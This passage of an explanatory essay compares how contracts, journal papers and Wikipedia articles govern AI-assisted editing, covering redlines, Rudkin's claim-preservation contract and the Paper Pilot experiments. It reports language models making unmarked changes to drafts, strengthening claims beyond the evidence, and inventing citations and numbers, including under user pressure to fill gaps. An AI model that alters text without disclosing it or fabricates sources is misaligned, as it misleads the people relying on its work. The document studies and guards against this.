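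The client decides which contract terms to offer or accept, and the lawyer follows those instructions. Lawyers record changes in a redline, a copy that marks every difference from the previous draft. The other side expects the redline to be complete, so an unmarked change can look like an attempt to hide it, even if a model made the change by accident. An unmarked change can also bind the client to something unintended, since people who sign a contract are generally bound by clauses they didn't notice.

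The redline should come from a program that compares the new draft with the last draft the other side sent. Comparing the new draft with the lawyer's own working copy could hide changes that a model made in an earlier round.

AlShikh's test suggests that unmentioned changes are a practical risk, but its tasks involved drafting from instructions, so the rates could differ for revising an existing contract. Lawyers' duties of competence and confidentiality also apply when they use a model, so they have to check the result and consider whether they may send the client's draft to the company that runs the model.

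### Journals and Wikipedia

*From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (Rudkin, 2026) summarises the current guidance of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which makes human authors responsible for AI-assisted content and requires them to disclose the AI tools they used to produce the manuscript. That wording seems broad enough to include language editing. Journals can have their own rules, so authors should check the instructions of the journal they are submitting to. Rudkin's paper discloses that ChatGPT helped to consolidate drafts, find literature and revise the text, and that he reviewed the result.

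Wikipedia's rules are stricter. In November 2025, its English edition adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). By March 2026, the guideline prohibited using them to generate or rewrite any article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. They may also use one for "basic copyedits to their own writing" if a person reviews the suggestions and the model does not "introduce content of its own" (quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026).

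An earlier wording of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, found in a copy from the same month, allowed "refinements" instead of "basic copyedits". The change is sensible, because almost any rewrite could count as a refinement. The exception covers only the editor's own writing, so it doesn't permit running a model over other people's paragraphs. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reported in October that the ban was still in force.

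The guideline warns that a model can go further than the editor asked and change a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia bans use of AI generated content* quotes the same warning. The footnote remains and looks as reliable as before. Anyone can find the change in the page's public history, but they have to open the source to see that it is wrong.

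Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May 2026, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Under the rule, editors may use models to proofread their own text, but the person who adds the text has final responsibility for it.

### A contract for the paper's claims

Journal rules make authors responsible for the text but don't give them a way to keep its claims fixed during an edit. Rudkin proposes that they write down the limits of the claims first, in what he calls a claim-preservation contract. His example is an invented study of a social programme:

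| Part of the contract | Example |
|---|---|
| Authorised claim | Taking part in the programme "is associated with" less non-participation later |
| Prohibited claim | The programme reduces non-participation |
| Limit of the evidence | The study observed people and can't identify the programme's effect |
| Required qualification | The researchers didn't assign people to the programme at random |
| Fixed terms | "Exposure" means recorded contact with the programme, and "participation" means the later outcome |

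Rudkin then ranks the demands that an edit has to meet, so that an editor knows which one wins when they conflict:

1. Verified evidence and correct mathematics
2. The claim-preservation contract
3. Binding requirements from the journal, its editors or its reviewers
4. The journal's usual style
5. General writing advice
6. Local preferences

An editor who wants to shorten the paper can't cut the sentence about random assignment, because the contract requires it and outranks general writing advice such as brevity. The contract also stops an editor from alternating between "exposure" and "participation" to avoid repetition. A reviewer's demand for a stronger conclusion ranks third, so the authors can't meet it without better evidence.

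The contract catches an error that a list of protected hedges would miss. An editor might try to fix "the programme reduces non-participation" by writing "may reduce". Rudkin points out that a hedge can't supply evidence the study lacks, and the softened sentence is still about cause and effect. The authorised wording describes an association instead.

Authors can still change the contract after a new analysis or a change of mind, but they have to treat the change as a new decision about the research, not as polishing. The same distinction would help with the fridge sentence. The contract could allow a recommendation to check regularly but rule out any fixed schedule until the manager chooses one.

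Rudkin says he did not study whether any of this works, and all of his examples are made up. The ranking is still useful because it turns vague disagreements about style into questions an author can answer. But an author who gives the contract to a model has to check that the model followed it.

### Revision locked to evidence

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) proposes a more elaborate procedure for writing papers with a chat model. The person responsible for the paper has to approve the work at eight points, including the choice of literature, the evidence, the claims, each section and the final version. The model labels every claim as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for something missing. It can review the text and give advice, but it can't approve anything.

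Revisions may improve clarity and structure. A revision fails if it adds content that nobody can trace to evidence, changes the meaning of a result, turns an assumption into a fact or removes a sign of uncertainty without approval. Any new number, method, comparison or citation has to go through the evidence check again. A log links each claim to its evidence and to the decision to accept or reject it.

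Jha and colleagues did test part of this. They gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 the same tasks with and without a short version of the rules, and had programs score the results:

| Test | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misattributed citations, GPT-5.2 | 34 of 135 | 0 of 60 |
| Missing results replaced by an invented number, GPT-4o mini | 60 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
| Missing results replaced by an invented number, GPT-5.2 | 22 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
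| Revisions that drifted from the evidence, both models | 45 of 45 | 28 of 45 |

The last row is the most relevant to editing. The models received short, suitably hedged paragraphs and the data behind them, and had to make the paragraphs more polished and compelling for a leading journal. A revision counted as drifting if it added an unsupported number or promotional or comparative words, or if it had fewer hedges than the original. The rules eliminated the promotional words and cut the hedges lost per revision from about 3.4 to 0.9, but 62 percent of the revisions still drifted.

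The experiment gave the same paragraphs to the same models with and without rules about content, a comparison that the study of student essays lacked. The results suggest that such rules help with prose as well as code, but aren't enough. The evidence is preliminary, since the experiment used only three invented paragraphs and two models from one company. The request also encouraged stronger claims, as in Yang and Wang's experiment. The scoring is crude too, because a program that counts hedges will penalise a harmless cut from "may possibly" to "may" and miss claims that became stronger in other ways.

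Jha and colleagues also tested how models respond to pressure to fill a gap. In the citation task, the models had left placeholders where the supplied papers didn't cover a topic. The user then told them that the journal's editor wouldn't accept placeholders and wanted real citations. GPT-4o mini gave an invented or unapproved citation for 26 of 36 gaps. GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24, and otherwise asked for suitable papers. An engineer who tells a model to "finish" a specification with open TBD entries puts the same kind of pressure on it. It is safer to supply the missing values or leave the entries open.

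None of these tests included the human approvals, which are the main part of the proposal. So nobody has shown that the eight approval points catch the remaining drift, or that busy authors would still take the approvals seriously when they reach the last one.

### The fields compared

These are the usual arrangements, and local rules can differ.

| Document | What an editor must not alter | Who can set a threshold or method | Record of changes | Who reviews the edit |
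|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note or letter | Negations, sides, drugs, doses, measurements, uncertainty | The treating clinician | Version history of the patient's record | The clinician, before it goes out |
| Clinical protocol | Limits, schedules, criteria for who is included | The clinical lead or committee, or the trial's sponsor | Numbered versions and amendments | The approving committee, and an ethics committee for trials |
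| Engineering requirement | "Shall", "should" and "may", values, units, conditions, open TBD entries | The responsible engineer, with the customer's approval | Change request and approved versions | The project's change board and the people who test the requirement |
| Contract | Agreed clauses, defined terms, amounts, deadlines, exceptions | The parties | Redline against the other side's last draft | Lawyers for both sides |
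| Research paper | Results, hedges, limits on claims, technical terms | The authors, on the basis of the study | Tracked drafts, plus a disclosure of AI use | All the authors, then the journal's editors and reviewers |
| Wikipedia article | Anything that the cited source has to support | Published sources, not the editor | Public page history | The person making the edit, then other editors |
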